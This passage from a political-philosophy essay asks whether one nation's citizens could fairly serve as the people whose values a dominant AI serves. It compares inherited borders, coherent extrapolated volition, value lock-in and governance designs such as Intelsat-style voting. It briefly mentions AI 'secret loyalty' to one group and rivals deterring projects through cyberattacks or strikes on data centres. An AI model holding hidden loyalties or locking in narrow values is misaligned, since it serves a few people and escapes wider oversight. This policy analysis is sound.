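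Neither result shows that borders cause poverty, because the history that produces a country's borders also affects its income. There are also large exceptions, such as Belgium, with 63.9% of its people in split groups, and Switzerland, with 95.7% because its people share a language with Germany, France or Italy. Switzerland has most of the protections that many African countries lacked. Its cantons make many of their own decisions, its people can easily move to neighbouring countries, and no neighbour arms its French speakers. Switzerland has also long been rich and peaceful, so we can't tell from its example which of these advantages matters.

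### When one condition fails alone

Frazer observes in *Including the Unaffected* that most recent writing about who should have a vote concerns people wrongly left out. The African studies, however, mostly measure harm to people whom a border wrongly included. The four conditions help these two groups differently, and each condition depends on some of the others.

| Condition | Wrongful inclusion | Wrongful exclusion | Depends on |
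|---|---|---|---|
| Rough balance of power | Helps little | Other states can resist on outsiders' behalf | Many independent states |
| Many independent states | Offers refuge and a better example | Outsiders' own state can refuse, and foreign mistakes stay abroad | Some balance of power; limited reach |
| Ability to leave | People can go, or threaten to | Helps little, unless the state that affects them lets them in | Many independent states; limited reach |
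| Limits on reach | Practical and legal limits leave people alone | Territorial limits stop decisions at the border | Some balance of power; courts that enforce the law |

The conditions depend on one another, so they tend to fail together, and it is hard to find a case where only one failed. The Afar of Ethiopia come fairly close. They are mostly herders, and their homeland in the north-eastern lowlands extends into Eritrea and Djibouti. Under the emperors they largely governed themselves. In 1975 Ethiopia's new military government nationalised all land and ended their autonomy, and the Afar began a rebellion to secede.

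Ethiopia's border with Djibouti dated from the 1890s and did not move. The United States and the Soviet Union still checked each other, and Ethiopia's neighbours could still refuse its demands. People could still get out, as the Afar sultan did when he escaped to Saudi Arabia. But the government in Addis Ababa now reached further into Afar life.

The other three conditions did little to make up for this. The sultan was safe in Saudi Arabia, but a herder who walked to Djibouti had to leave behind the pasture that the government had taken. Like Adam Smith's landowner, he depended on land he couldn't take with him. The emperor's weak control of the lowlands had probably mattered more to most of the Afar than the other three conditions combined.

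The government had also changed, so the case isn't a clean experiment. The new rulers killed opponents all over Ethiopia, and a rebellion began in Tigray the same year. But a brutal government does less damage to people it can't reach, so the change of government doesn't count much against the explanation. Something similar had happened earlier in the Ogaden, an Ethiopian region where nearly everyone is Somali. Fighting there grew when the government first tried to collect taxes systematically, although newly independent Somalia was also encouraging the rebels.

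### Bearable for whom?

A Danish teacher can easily live with Denmark's borders because she can vote and can work anywhere in the European Union. A farmer in Chad can't easily vote his government out, and few rich countries would give him a visa. In *Aliens and Citizens* (1987), the political philosopher Joseph Carens called citizenship in the Western democracies "the modern equivalent of feudal privilege" because people inherit it and it greatly improves their prospects. He thought it hard to justify on close examination.

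Ayelet Shachar, a legal scholar, compares citizenship to inherited property in *The Birthright Lottery* (2009). Landowning families in England used to tie up their estates so that the land could pass only down the family line. Shachar thinks birthright citizenship passes on wealth and security in much the same way, with less scrutiny than we now give to inherited land. She would let countries keep birthright citizenship but have the rich ones pay a levy to improve the lives of children born elsewhere.

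The obvious reply to both is that "tolerable" is a weaker claim than "just". Someone can believe that Denmark's border gives Danes an unfair advantage and still think people on both sides can live with it. But serfs lived with feudalism for centuries, and few people would say they could *reasonably* live with it. So for today's borders to be tolerable, the farmer needs a good reason to accept them, beyond having no choice.

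He has a few. Denmark can't tax him or send him to war, and France no longer governs Chad, as it did until 1960. But the ability to leave does very little for him, or for most of the 900 million adults who say they would move abroad if they could. Carens objected to this. He wanted rich countries to let people in, which doesn't require abolishing their borders, so his objection is compatible with the explanation. He would say, correctly, that one of the explanation's conditions never held for most of the world's poor.

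Stateless people get even less. The United Nations refugee agency had counted about 4.4 million of them by the end of 2024, and the real number is probably higher. A 1982 law in Myanmar denied citizenship to most of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. In 2017 the army drove more than 700,000 of them into Bangladesh, which took them in but won't make them citizens and keeps most of them in camps. Having nearly two hundred independent states hasn't helped them much, because each can leave them to the others. Bangladesh's police can easily reach them, but no government has to bargain for them, and without passports they can't legally go anywhere else.

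So the reply works for the Danish teacher, partly works for the farmer in Chad and fails for the Rohingya. If a national AI project weakened the four conditions, the teacher would have the most to lose because she has the most now. The others could still lose something, since a Rohingya refugee in Bangladesh depends on the Bangladeshi government being able to refuse if a stronger state wants him sent back.

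### Habit, identity and the cost of change

People might have accepted their borders for reasons unrelated to the four conditions, the simplest being habit. Hume thought that most people no more ask why they obey their government than why things fall. People can take a border for granted in the same way if it was there before anyone's grandparents were born.

Habit probably explains why few people in Portugal think about the Spanish border. It explains less well why people stop accepting a border. The Afar had nearly eighty years to get used to theirs, but rebelled when the government changed how it treated them.

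There is better evidence for national identity. In *Nationalism versus Ethnic Identity in Sub-Saharan Africa* (1991), William Miles and David Rochefort surveyed Hausa villagers on both sides of the border between Niger and Nigeria. The villagers did not rank being Hausa above being citizens of their country, and many felt closer to fellow citizens of other ethnic groups than to Hausa across the border. The political scientists Houle and Conroy-Krutz argue that splitting an ethnic group between countries weakened its members' attachment to it, which would mean that people's identities gradually came to match the borders.

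This is a problem for one of the four conditions, limits on the state's reach, because governments often build a national identity by reaching further into people's lives. The historian Eugen Weber argued in *Peasants into Frenchmen* (1976) that many country people in France hardly thought of themselves as French until schools, roads and military service changed that in the late nineteenth century. If he is right, France's borders became easier to bear as the state's reach grew. The Afar had the opposite experience in Ethiopia, where the government took their land and gave them no say in the matter. The French state took a peasant's sons for the army, but it also gave him a vote and taught his children to read. Limits on reach therefore matter most to people who have no say in how the state governs them.

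The third rival explanation is that people may accept bad borders because moving them usually means war. In 1967 the south-eastern region of Nigeria declared independence as Biafra. It lost the war that followed, and a million or more people died, most of them from hunger. People who saw that war might decide to accept almost any border.

We can test whether people accepted a border or only feared challenging it by looking at what they did once leaving became less dangerous. In December 1991, with the Soviet Union falling apart, over 90% of Ukrainian voters chose independence, so their earlier silence had evidently been a poor guide to what they wanted. In 2014 Scotland held a referendum that the British government had promised to respect, and 55% voted to stay in the United Kingdom. Fear of war can explain why people put up with the Soviet Union, but Scots faced no threat of war and still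 voted to stay, though they may have been worried about their pensions.

None of these rival explanations replaces the four conditions. But identity and fear were clearly much of the reason people tolerated borders in many places, so a border could remain bearable for some time after the conditions had gone.

### Borders that can change later

The Scots also knew they could ask for another vote one day. People may find it easier to accept a mistake if they expect a chance to correct it, which would make the possibility of revision a fifth condition. Unlike the other four, which limit how much harm a bad border does at any time, revision limits how long the harm lasts.

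Moving the border also lets a herder change countries without abandoning his land, which he would have to do if he emigrated.

Some countries have separated peacefully. In 1905 Norwegians voted 368,208 to 184 to leave their union with Sweden, and Sweden let them go. Czechoslovakia's politicians divided the country in 1993 without a referendum, although polls suggested that most people in both halves would have preferred to stay together. Montenegro left its union with Serbia in 2006 after 55.5% voted for independence, just over the 55% that the European Union had asked for.

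Switzerland found a practical way to redraw a border without first deciding which electorate was the correct one. Many French speakers in the Jura wanted to leave the mostly German-speaking canton of Bern. In 1974 the whole region voted narrowly for a new canton. The southern districts then held their own vote and chose to stay with Bern, and after that, villages along the new border could choose their canton. Each vote left fewer people in a canton they did not want. The town of Moutier changed cantons in January 2026. Less was at stake than with a border between countries.

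Northern Ireland offers the best evidence that the mere possibility of changing a border can make it easier to bear. The 1998 Good Friday Agreement left the border where it was, but committed Britain to give up Northern Ireland if a majority there ever voted for a united Ireland. Arrhenius cites an estimate that 96% of Catholics voted for the agreement, compared with 52% of Protestants. Most nationalists were evidently willing to live with a border they wanted to abolish, as long as they had a peaceful way to abolish it. The agreement also freed prisoners and gave nationalists a share of government, so we can't attribute all of those votes to the border clause.

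Governments can change too, which sometimes makes a bad border easier to live with without moving it. Franco kept Catalan out of Spain's schools for decades. Within four years of his death in 1975, Catalonia had its own government again. A dictator's rule ends when he dies, if not before, but values built into an AI might last indefinitely.

People in much of the world have never had a realistic hope of changing borders peacefully. When African governments agreed to keep the colonial borders, they made wars between their states less likely, but they also left groups like the Ewe with little hope of undoing their division. Since then, only Eritrea and South Sudan have broken away and won general recognition, both after decades of fighting. Borders did great harm in Africa, and the lack of a way to change them may have been part of the reason. But nearly every African country agreed to keep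 its borders, so there are hardly any others on the continent to compare them with.

Revising borders also depends on the older conditions. A new state needs other states to recognise it and the strongest power nearby to let it secede. Even then, people can make the wrong choice. Nearly 99% of voters in South Sudan chose independence in 2011, and within three years their new leaders were at war with each other.

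## Taking one nation's citizens as the people whose values the AI serves

Anyone who builds an AI to serve people's values has to decide which people to include. The AI tries to work out what these people, called its *extrapolation base*, would value after ideal reflection, and to serve those values. No agreed principle says who belongs in a demos, and engineers with a deadline are unlikely to find one. But a national project could adopt its country's list of citizens without any theory of who ought to be on it, much as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic's models in June 2026.

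This idea tends to appear as a passing assumption. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024), which uses legal theory to improve public deliberation about AI, holds that an AI must represent the values of "the society from which AI emerges". It also expresses hope for reasoning across cultures, so it doesn't argue for limiting those values to one nation's. Still, the designers of an AI built in the United States could easily take "the society" to mean the American people.

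### Coherent extrapolated volition

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the best-known scheme for serving people's idealised values in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He imagines a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his instructions without giving him what he wants. Yudkowsky uses the word *volition* for the choice Fred would make if he knew better.

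The AI would *extrapolate* someone's volition by working out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the person they wish they were, and had grown up further alongside other people. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred. The AI would not count his wish to kill Steve.

The result is *coherent* where many people's extrapolated wishes agree, and the AI acts only there. Strength matters as well as numbers, so a strong, settled preference held by 10% of people might offset a mild, confused one held by 60%. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account, gives the example that nearly everyone would want an AI not to turn them into paperclips, but they would never agree on pizza toppings. The AI should therefore keep people from being turned into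 paperclips but not choose their toppings.

Nobody knows how to build this, and even Yudkowsky later called it far too hard for a first attempt at advanced AI. *Position* (2026) objects that it requires solving the whole problem of extrapolation. *Positive Alignment* (2026) doesn't assume that people's ideas of a good life would ever converge. But a project that used an easier method, such as surveying the public or asking a citizens' assembly to write rules for its AI, would still have to decide whom to include.

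Yudkowsky would have the AI serve the values of everyone alive. He thinks the programmers have no special right to decide humanity's future, and he wants to avoid giving people a reason to fight over the AI before it exists. He imagines that al-Qaeda's programmers are building a superintelligence and ask themselves what advice they would give an American atheist who was building one. The atheist would ignore advice to include only Muslims, but they might persuade him to include everybody. They should then follow the same advice themselves. The test also applies to an American who wants to include only Americans, because a programmer in Beijing could use any general argument for putting one's own citizens first.

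### A national list for a worldwide AI

The case against a national extrapolation base has three steps.

1. People could live with citizenship as a list of who decides because the four background conditions limited the harm that a bad list did.
2. A dominant AI would make decisions for the whole world, on almost any subject, while the list stayed national.
3. So the reason people had for accepting the list in its old use doesn't carry over to the new one.

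In Miller's terms, the domain and scope would grow enormously while the constituency stayed the same.

The first step is open to doubt, because habit, national identity and fear of war also helped people tolerate their borders. But these factors don't support the new use of the list either. National identity may explain why a Texan accepts decisions made in Washington, but it gives a Nigerian no reason to accept them.

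The second step applies only if the AI is dominant. If Swiss ministries used a model built around Swiss values, hardly any foreigners would have grounds to complain, because the rest of the world could use other models.

The United States shows how large the mismatch could be. It has about 340 million residents, and roughly 93% of them are citizens, so the list covers nearly everyone who lives under American law. The world has about 8.3 billion people. If the same list, with about 320 million names on it, determined the values of an AI that governed everyone, it would cover

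320 million ÷ 8.3 billion ≈ 3.9%

of them. For every citizen on the list, about 25 people would be missing. A Chinese list would cover about 17% of the world, and a Portuguese one about 0.1%.

Suppose the AI considers a scheme to cool the planet that would slightly improve American harvests but bring drought elsewhere. Each citizen gains *g* and each foreigner loses 1. If the AI added up everyone's gains and losses equally, it would go ahead only if *g* were above 25. If it counted only citizens, any gain would be enough. Coherent extrapolated volition is more complicated than a sum, but it too can weigh only the wishes of people in the base. The strong objections of 8 billion foreigners would have no weight unless the citizens cared about them.

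### What the literature already says

No published work seems to make this whole argument. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) comes close to the second step by questioning whether one country can legitimately make decisions that could affect all of humanity. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) argues that choosing the goals of a single all-powerful system amounts to choosing humanity's future, so humanity must make that choice. Neither paper addresses why people put up with national lists before.

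The philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that designers should look for principles that people with different beliefs can accept as fair, rather than try to find the true morality and program it in. Even if they found it, he says, reasonable people would still disagree, and the designers would be imposing it on them.

One option is to align an AI with the principles of justice of the society where it operates. Gabriel finds this appealing but limited, for three reasons. Some societies accept oppressive practices, and governing a territory doesn't give anyone the right to use AI however they like. Decent societies also come into conflict because they disagree about what is right. Finally, advanced AI, like the internet, may be a global technology that is hard to divide into national versions. This last worry applies most strongly to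 a dominant AI, which would apply one society's principles in all the others.

He suggests three ways to find fair principles, and a national list does badly on each.

The first is to look for principles, such as human rights, that people around the world already accept, perhaps for different reasons. Foreigners would have little reason to accept a rule that counted only Americans' values. Human rights might protect them from the worst treatment, but Gabriel notes that the most widely accepted rights mostly forbid things and give little guidance on which goals an AI should pursue.

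The second is John Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, a thought experiment in which people choose without knowing who they are. Someone who didn't know her nationality would have about a 1 in 26 chance of being on the American list, so she would be unwise to choose that list.

The third approach is to let people vote on the principles. That requires deciding who can vote, which is the boundary problem again. Gabriel asks whether individuals or states should be represented, but doesn't answer the question.

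*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) comes close to the first step, though it is about AI users, not borders. An AI assistant that refuses on principle to buy meat doesn't coerce you as long as you can use another assistant or walk to the butcher, but it does if everyone has to shop through it. So whether people can live with somebody else's values in an AI depends on background conditions, just as it does with borders.

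They think that anyone who defends democratic control of AI as a way to prevent wrongful coercion must show that an AI's values can really coerce people, that this coercion has no other justification, that a democratic process can justify it, and that leaving the choice of values to experts can't solve the problem.

A dominant AI would make the first of these much easier to show, because there would be no other AI to use. A national vote would have trouble with the third. It might justify the AI's values to the Americans who voted, but it is hard to see how it could justify them to people who weren't allowed to. Steingrüber and Baum also point out that somebody must first justify the rules of the democratic process, which leads to much the same regress as a vote on who may vote. They don't think any of the four is easy to establish. They also note that experts could prevent coercion by making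 sure people always had several different AIs to choose from.

### Citizens have working institutions

A good reason to favour citizens is that they can do something if the project goes wrong. An American who thinks it is breaking the law can sue, complain to a senator or vote against the president. Humanity as a whole has no equivalent court or parliament. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that people come to see power over them as rightful through their own country's institutions, and that no single global design could achieve this everywhere. International talks are a poor substitute so far because the vast majority of states are not directly involved in them, as *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) observes. If only Americans can enforce the project's promises, a promise to serve everyone may be worth less than a promise to serve Americans.

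This is a strong argument for having American courts and Congress supervise an American project, but a weaker one for having the AI serve only Americans, because the people who supervise a project need not be the people it serves. The trustees of a British charity answer to British courts for how they run a clinic in Malawi, and they can't spend the clinic's money on themselves. Congress could similarly require the project to include everyone in its extrapolation base, and American judges could enforce the law. But a later Congress could repeal it, and foreigners couldn't vote against the members who did so.

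The institutions might also do less for citizens than the argument assumes. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that theories of accountability take for granted that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. Voters can judge a central bank by its record on inflation, but they would find it much harder to check whether an AI had correctly worked out what they would want after a century of reflection.

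### Every other list is open to dispute

An unsigned comment on the Arbital page imagines people arguing about whose values the AI should serve. Alice wants equal weight for every living person. Carol, who is rich, prefers to weight people by their current influence. Dennis would add everyone who has ever lived, and Evelyn, who has many children, would add future generations. The commenter sees no obvious winner, and notes that equal weights would sharply reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs. A defender of including only one nation's citizens could say that this at least satisfies the government that can shut the project down.

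Yudkowsky's defence of including all living people also has a gap. On Arbital, he argues for leaving out other mammals because, if it is right to include them, our extrapolated selves will want to do so anyway, and if it is wrong, including them at the start could make the mistake permanent. He admits that the people who paid for the AI could use the same argument to leave out everybody else. His main reply is that other people, unlike animals, can protest or withdraw their support. But this makes a person's inclusion depend on how much trouble they can cause. For uncontacted tribes, who can't do either, his main reason for inclusion is that it would be unkind to ignore them.

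The worldwide list has problems, but it is still better than the others. People disagree about whether sixteen-year-olds should vote, but that disagreement doesn't justify restricting the vote to landowners. An American list would exclude about 96% of the living people whom the AI's decisions affect and bind. Under both the all-affected and the all-subjected principle, that exclusion would be wrong.

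The list of a nation's citizens is also less settled than it looks. In 2004 Irish voters ended automatic citizenship for some children born in Ireland to foreign parents. People born in American Samoa are American nationals but not citizens. The project's designers would have to choose a date for the list and decide the hard cases, so they would still need some theory of who should count.

A government might also change its list of citizens before the designers copied it. In February 2023, Nicaragua took away the citizenship of more than 300 of its critics. A government would have a much stronger reason to do this if the list also determined whose values a dominant AI would serve.

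### An authoritarian rival

Suppose the realistic alternative to an American project is an AI that obeys the leaders of the Chinese Communist Party. A Kenyan has no say in either, but she might reasonably prefer the AI built around the considered values of 320 million people used to free elections, since they would probably leave her more freedom than a small group of party officials would. In an online discussion titled *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, one commenter tends to favour the United States but would not want to entrust humanity's future to either country.

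The Kenyan's preference seems sensible, but it concerns who builds the AI, not whose values it serves. The United States could build it first and still have it serve everybody's values. An AI that served the considered values of Chinese citizens wouldn't take orders from the party, and might well try to end the party's censorship. Distrust of the party is therefore a poor reason to exclude 1.4 billion people who never had a chance to vote it out.

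Including other nations' citizens might even help the democratic project win. China would have less reason to race against the project or sabotage it if it believed the AI would serve Chinese people too. But a project in a hurry might model Americans fairly well and everyone else badly, and acting on a crude guess at what Kenyans want could do them more harm than good. Yudkowsky thinks rough modelling might be enough to find the few things nearly everyone agrees on, but he doesn't claim to know.

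If the only choices really were an AI that serves the citizens of one democracy and an AI that follows a dictator's orders, most foreigners should probably choose the first. But they would still expect the project to serve a broader group if there was time to arrange it.

### Can concern replace a say?

Perhaps the list matters less than it seems because Americans, after ideal reflection, would care about foreigners. Suppose they give a foreigner's loss a fraction *w* of the weight they give an equal gain of their own. Because there are 25 foreigners for every citizen, the AI will go ahead with the cooling scheme only if

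g > 25w.

| Weight given to a foreigner (*w*) | Gain each citizen needs (*g*), if each foreigner loses 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | Any gain |
| 0.01 | More than 0.25 |
| 0.04 | More than 1 |
| 1 | More than 25 |

If American citizens gave each foreigner just 4% of the weight they gave themselves, the AI would reject any scheme that harmed each foreigner as much as it benefited each American. Foreigners so outnumber Americans that even a little concern for each of them adds up, which makes this the most promising defence of a national list.

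But nobody knows what *w* would be. Gabriel cites Hume's view that a person can be fully informed, reason perfectly and still want to harm others. Yudkowsky relies on people's wish to be better than they are. He thinks most people have this wish, but calls his own evidence for it worthless. He accepts that 80% of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. If the AI used a national list, foreigners would have no vote on such a proposal.

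There is also a problem with using this defence to justify leaving people out. If Americans' considered values would turn out the same as everyone else's, Americans would lose nothing by including everyone, and if not, foreigners have good reason to want their own values counted.

People who act out of concern for others can also give them the wrong thing. In 1980 the US Supreme Court upheld an award of about $105 million to the Sioux for the Black Hills, which the United States had taken in 1877. The Sioux refused the money because they wanted the land. The award has since grown to more than $1 billion, and they still haven't taken it.

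Even if an AI got everything right, people might object to having no control over it. Rost applies Pettit's idea of domination and concludes that a perfectly benevolent superintelligence would still dominate people who had no effective way to contest its decisions. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) similarly complains that people in poor countries feature prominently as beneficiaries in essays by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, but have no part in deciding what AGI should be or which risks are acceptable. In one of these essays, for example, Dario Amodei predicts that AI could bring sub-Saharan Africa up to China's current income per person within a decade.

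Being in the extrapolation base doesn't really give someone a say either. An AI can model a Nigerian farmer's wishes without asking him anything, and he can't vote it out if it gets them wrong. Americans in a national base would be in the same position. A worldwide base would count the farmer's wishes directly, so he would no longer depend on Americans to care about him, but it wouldn't give anyone control over the AI.

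Limiting what the AI may decide would help with both problems, because less would depend on who was on the list. Masley explains in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* that in a pluralist democracy, people who disagree deeply can stop one another from imposing a single way of life. Most Americans are Christian, for example, but they can't make anyone go to church. Yudkowsky likewise hopes that humanity's extrapolated volition would choose a few background rules rather than manage the details of people's lives.

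### Values that last

Rulers have usually found it hard to make their values last, because they die, their successors have other ideas, or a rival overthrows them. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could remove all three obstacles. An AI doesn't age. It could store many exact copies of its original goals and check each new version of itself against them. If it were also dominant, no rival could overthrow it. They think an institution run this way could pursue the same values for millions of years. Their forecast is about machines that nobody has built, and it assumes engineers can specify an AI's goals precisely enough to preserve them.

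Yudkowsky designed his scheme partly to prevent such a mistake. He asks how Americans in 1800 would have reacted to America in 2000, and suspects that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. If they had given an AI their moral rules, it might have enforced those rules ever since. Extrapolation is supposed to allow for moral growth, and the AI could replace the scheme if people would want that after enough reflection. Gabriel also warns against tying AI too closely to the morality of the present.

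If the AI served only one nation's citizens, only their views after reflection would count. The AI could include the rest of the world if those citizens would want that on reflection, but foreigners could not force it to. Excluded people have often won a place in a democracy by making themselves hard to ignore. British suffragettes smashed windows and went on hunger strike, and the government needed women's work during the First World War. A dominant AI might not need anything from the people it left out, and could easily stop them from damaging property in protest.

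Inherited borders can change, and people can change countries, but neither would necessarily change the list. If the Portuguese nurse moved to Chicago and became an American the year after the designers copied the list, she could vote for president, but the AI would still not count her values.

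## Ways to restore the conditions by agreement or design

The United States could reassure the nurse in Portugal without adding her name to any list. It could run the project jointly with other governments, sell part of it to foreigners, or accept rules that kept it out of Portuguese affairs. If these arrangements held, some of the conditions that made inherited borders bearable might survive a very powerful AI.

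### A shared project on the model of Intelsat

Intelsat was an organisation of governments that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites. In the early 1960s the United States could have built the network alone, but it invited its allies to share ownership. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), American officials wanted to win poorer countries away from the Soviet Union, and imposing an American system on them would have made that harder.

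The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) contains the original voting rules. Each member's votes depended on how much it expected to use the satellites, so the United States had about 60% at first. On fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets and launches, the members in favour had to hold at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member held alone. The United States could therefore block anything, but it couldn't act by itself on these matters. For some of these decisions, the margin dropped to 8.5 points after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 points, so the Europeans could delay a launch but couldn't stop one that everybody else wanted.

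Intelsat's permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973 and appears in the United Nations treaty series, ended the United States' veto. No governor on Intelsat's board could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the other governors divided any excess equally. A substantive decision needed the support of either at least four governors with at least two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, regardless of their share of the votes. On a board of 20, any 17 governors could therefore overrule the United States.

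Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, adapts this model to AI. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project.

| | American votes | What a major decision needs | Can the others overrule the United States? |
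|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat from 1964 | About 60%, never below half | The largest member's votes plus 12.5 points | No |
| Intelsat from 1973 | At most 40% | Four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all governors but three | Yes |
| MacAskill's proposal | 52% | Two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders | No |

With 52% of the votes, the United States could settle ordinary questions alone, but it would need at least five other founders to release a model or change the AI's basic values. This would restore some balance of power among the founders, but hardly any between them and other countries. The other eight founders would hold 15% of the votes, bringing the founders' total to 67%, just over two-thirds. If all the founders agreed, no other country could stop them.

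MacAskill admits that such a small group is unjust to most of the world, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get real international control. He also suggests that the smaller founders form a coalition before they approach the United States, so that they can bargain together. They could threaten, for example, to withhold the machines that make advanced chips. This order seems right, since the threat would lose its force if the United States learned to make the machines itself.

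### Foreign shareholders and rival companies

Foreigners can also get a stake in AI by buying shares in the companies that develop it. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that private companies develop AGI and that people and governments around the world own their shares. Some shares could carry more votes than others, and companies might cap any one country's holding at, say, 20%. The host government would promise not to nationalise the companies or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom thinks property law is a stronger protection than a new treaty, because rich and powerful people in many countries already depend on it.

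He compares the two kinds of ownership using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everybody has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. If Americans, who are 4.2% of the world's people, shared control of a national project equally and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's shareholdings. So selling shares would spread influence a little more widely than nationalisation, but a Nigerian farmer with no savings would have none under either. Bostrom replies that the farmer's government or a charity could buy shares for him, and that the realistic alternatives would give him even less.

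Shares give foreigners a form of voice but do little to limit the host government. Bostrom accepts that the government could still restrict what the companies sell abroad. The American order would have applied to a foreigner who owned part of Anthropic in June 2026 just as it did to any other foreigner. Governments can also freeze foreigners' assets, as Western governments did with about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022.

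With several companies, rivals might discover a *secret loyalty*, a hidden tendency in an AI to serve one person or group, as Forethought points out in its case against a single Western project. But if all the companies are in one country, they answer to the same government and do little to increase the number of independent states. Competing companies in several countries would protect outsiders better. They would also find it harder to slow down together, and if one refused to sell something dangerous, another might sell it.

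### Threatening to sabotage a project

Rivals can threaten sabotage without the United States agreeing to anything. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a state that tries to dominate the world through AI can expect other states to disable its project first. Rivals would begin with spying and cyberattacks, and could go as far as missile strikes on data centres. If the threat worked, it would preserve a rough balance of power, because no state could get far enough ahead to ignore the rest.

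*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that states will have this incentive whether or not anyone recommends it, so they should make it more predictable. Governments could say in advance what would provoke them, such as a large fleet of AIs doing AI research without people. They could also start with mild attacks as a warning and agree to inspections.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that the threat may not deter anyone. A state loses its programme whether it stops or its rivals destroy it, so it might as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a determined state would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, and might choose less alarming methods. That is a fair reply, but it describes slowing the state down more than stopping it.

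Rivals also need to know how far a project has got. Jason Ross Arnold points out in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that spies can count chips and data centres much more easily than they can spot a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had needed far less computing power than they expected.

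A frightened government might attack on weak evidence. Suppose it believes that foreign domination would be ten times as bad as the war its attack would start. If the attack would certainly work, it looks worthwhile once the chance of domination passes 10%. But at that threshold, nine out of ten attacks would hit a project that would not have dominated anyone.

Nigerians would benefit if the United States and China kept each other from dominating the world. But Nigeria can't sabotage an American data centre, so Nigerians would have no say in what the two countries settled for. Those countries could make a deal at everyone else's expense, just as Poland's neighbours kept one another in check until they agreed to divide it.

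### Limits on what the AI may do abroad

MacAskill's draft treaty would have the project promise not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty, and would forbid members from making the AI loyal to one country or person. Engineers could give the AI itself a stricter rule, such as taking no action inside another state without that state's consent. Such a rule would restore the territorial limit on reach and protect people in countries too weak to bargain for anything else.

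It is hard to say which actions the rule would cover. The project could affect other states without acting inside them, for example by cooling the planet from a ship in the middle of the ocean or by ceasing to supply Portugal's hospitals. A government's consent also may not protect its people. A dictator might gladly let the project find his opponents, and a government that depends on the project might be afraid to refuse its requests.

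In 1943 Britain and the United States agreed in Quebec that neither would use the atomic bomb, the most powerful technology of the day, against anyone else without the other's consent. Britain consented to its use in July 1945. It gave up its right of consent in January 1948, when it badly needed American economic aid.

### Promises to let people in

Proposals for sharing control of AI include little about migration. A group of countries could promise to let their own people leave and to admit a fixed number of people from anywhere else each year. Carens would go much further and open the borders of rich countries to nearly everyone. Either would restore part of the ability to leave, and people who stayed could put more pressure on their governments by threatening to go.

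Hong Kong shows why a promise of admission can be more dependable than a promise of good behaviour. In 1984 China promised Britain that Hong Kong would keep its way of life for fifty years after the handover in 1997. In 2020 Beijing imposed a national security law that Britain considered a breach of this promise but couldn't make China withdraw. Britain did control its own border, though, and in January 2021 it opened a route to settlement for Hong Kong people who held a form of British nationality left over from colonial rule. More than 150,000 have moved to Britain.

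Few governments would make such an offer to strangers. Admission also wouldn't let the nurse escape a decision that applied everywhere, so guaranteed exit has to be combined with limits on the project's reach.

States might want a right to leave too. Any member could quit the original Intelsat on three months' notice. A country that quit a shared AI project would need its own model and chips, or its independence wouldn't be worth much. The other members could let it take a copy of the model, but each extra copy would be another that could be stolen.

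### Rules that expire

A bad rule is easier to tolerate if people expect to renegotiate it in five years, just as a border is easier to tolerate if it might change. A shared project could set an expiry date on its allocation of votes, or on the list of people whose values the AI serves.

An expiry date works only if the members who like the old rules lose something when it passes. Intelsat's members hoped to replace their first agreement by 1 January 1970, but it stayed in force, and the United States kept its majority, until a new one replaced it three years later. MacAskill wants permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first, but that deadline could be missed in the same way.

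From 1689 the English Parliament usually authorised military discipline for only about a year at a time. A king who wanted a lawful standing army had to keep calling Parliament, and he also needed its taxes to pay the soldiers. An AI project could require regular renewal too, but nobody would believe a threat to switch off an AI that ran the hospitals. A milder penalty would be more credible. For example, the American share of the votes could fall from 52% to 40% at the renewal deadline unless the members had agreed on something else.

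### Keeping a promise after winning

Most of these designs depend on a promise that the leading state makes while it still needs other countries. If it cares only about its own interests, it will keep the promise as long as

P > B,

where *B* is what it would gain by breaking the promise and *P* is what the others could make it lose. Suppose that today it would gain 50 by seizing sole control of a shared project, but would lose 80 in chips, customers and foreign researchers. It keeps its promise. After its AI has made it dominant, it might gain 500 and lose only 5.

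This is why Hendrycks and Khoja think an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia. Forethought also leaves open whether anyone could enforce an agreement against a member with a decisive strategic advantage.

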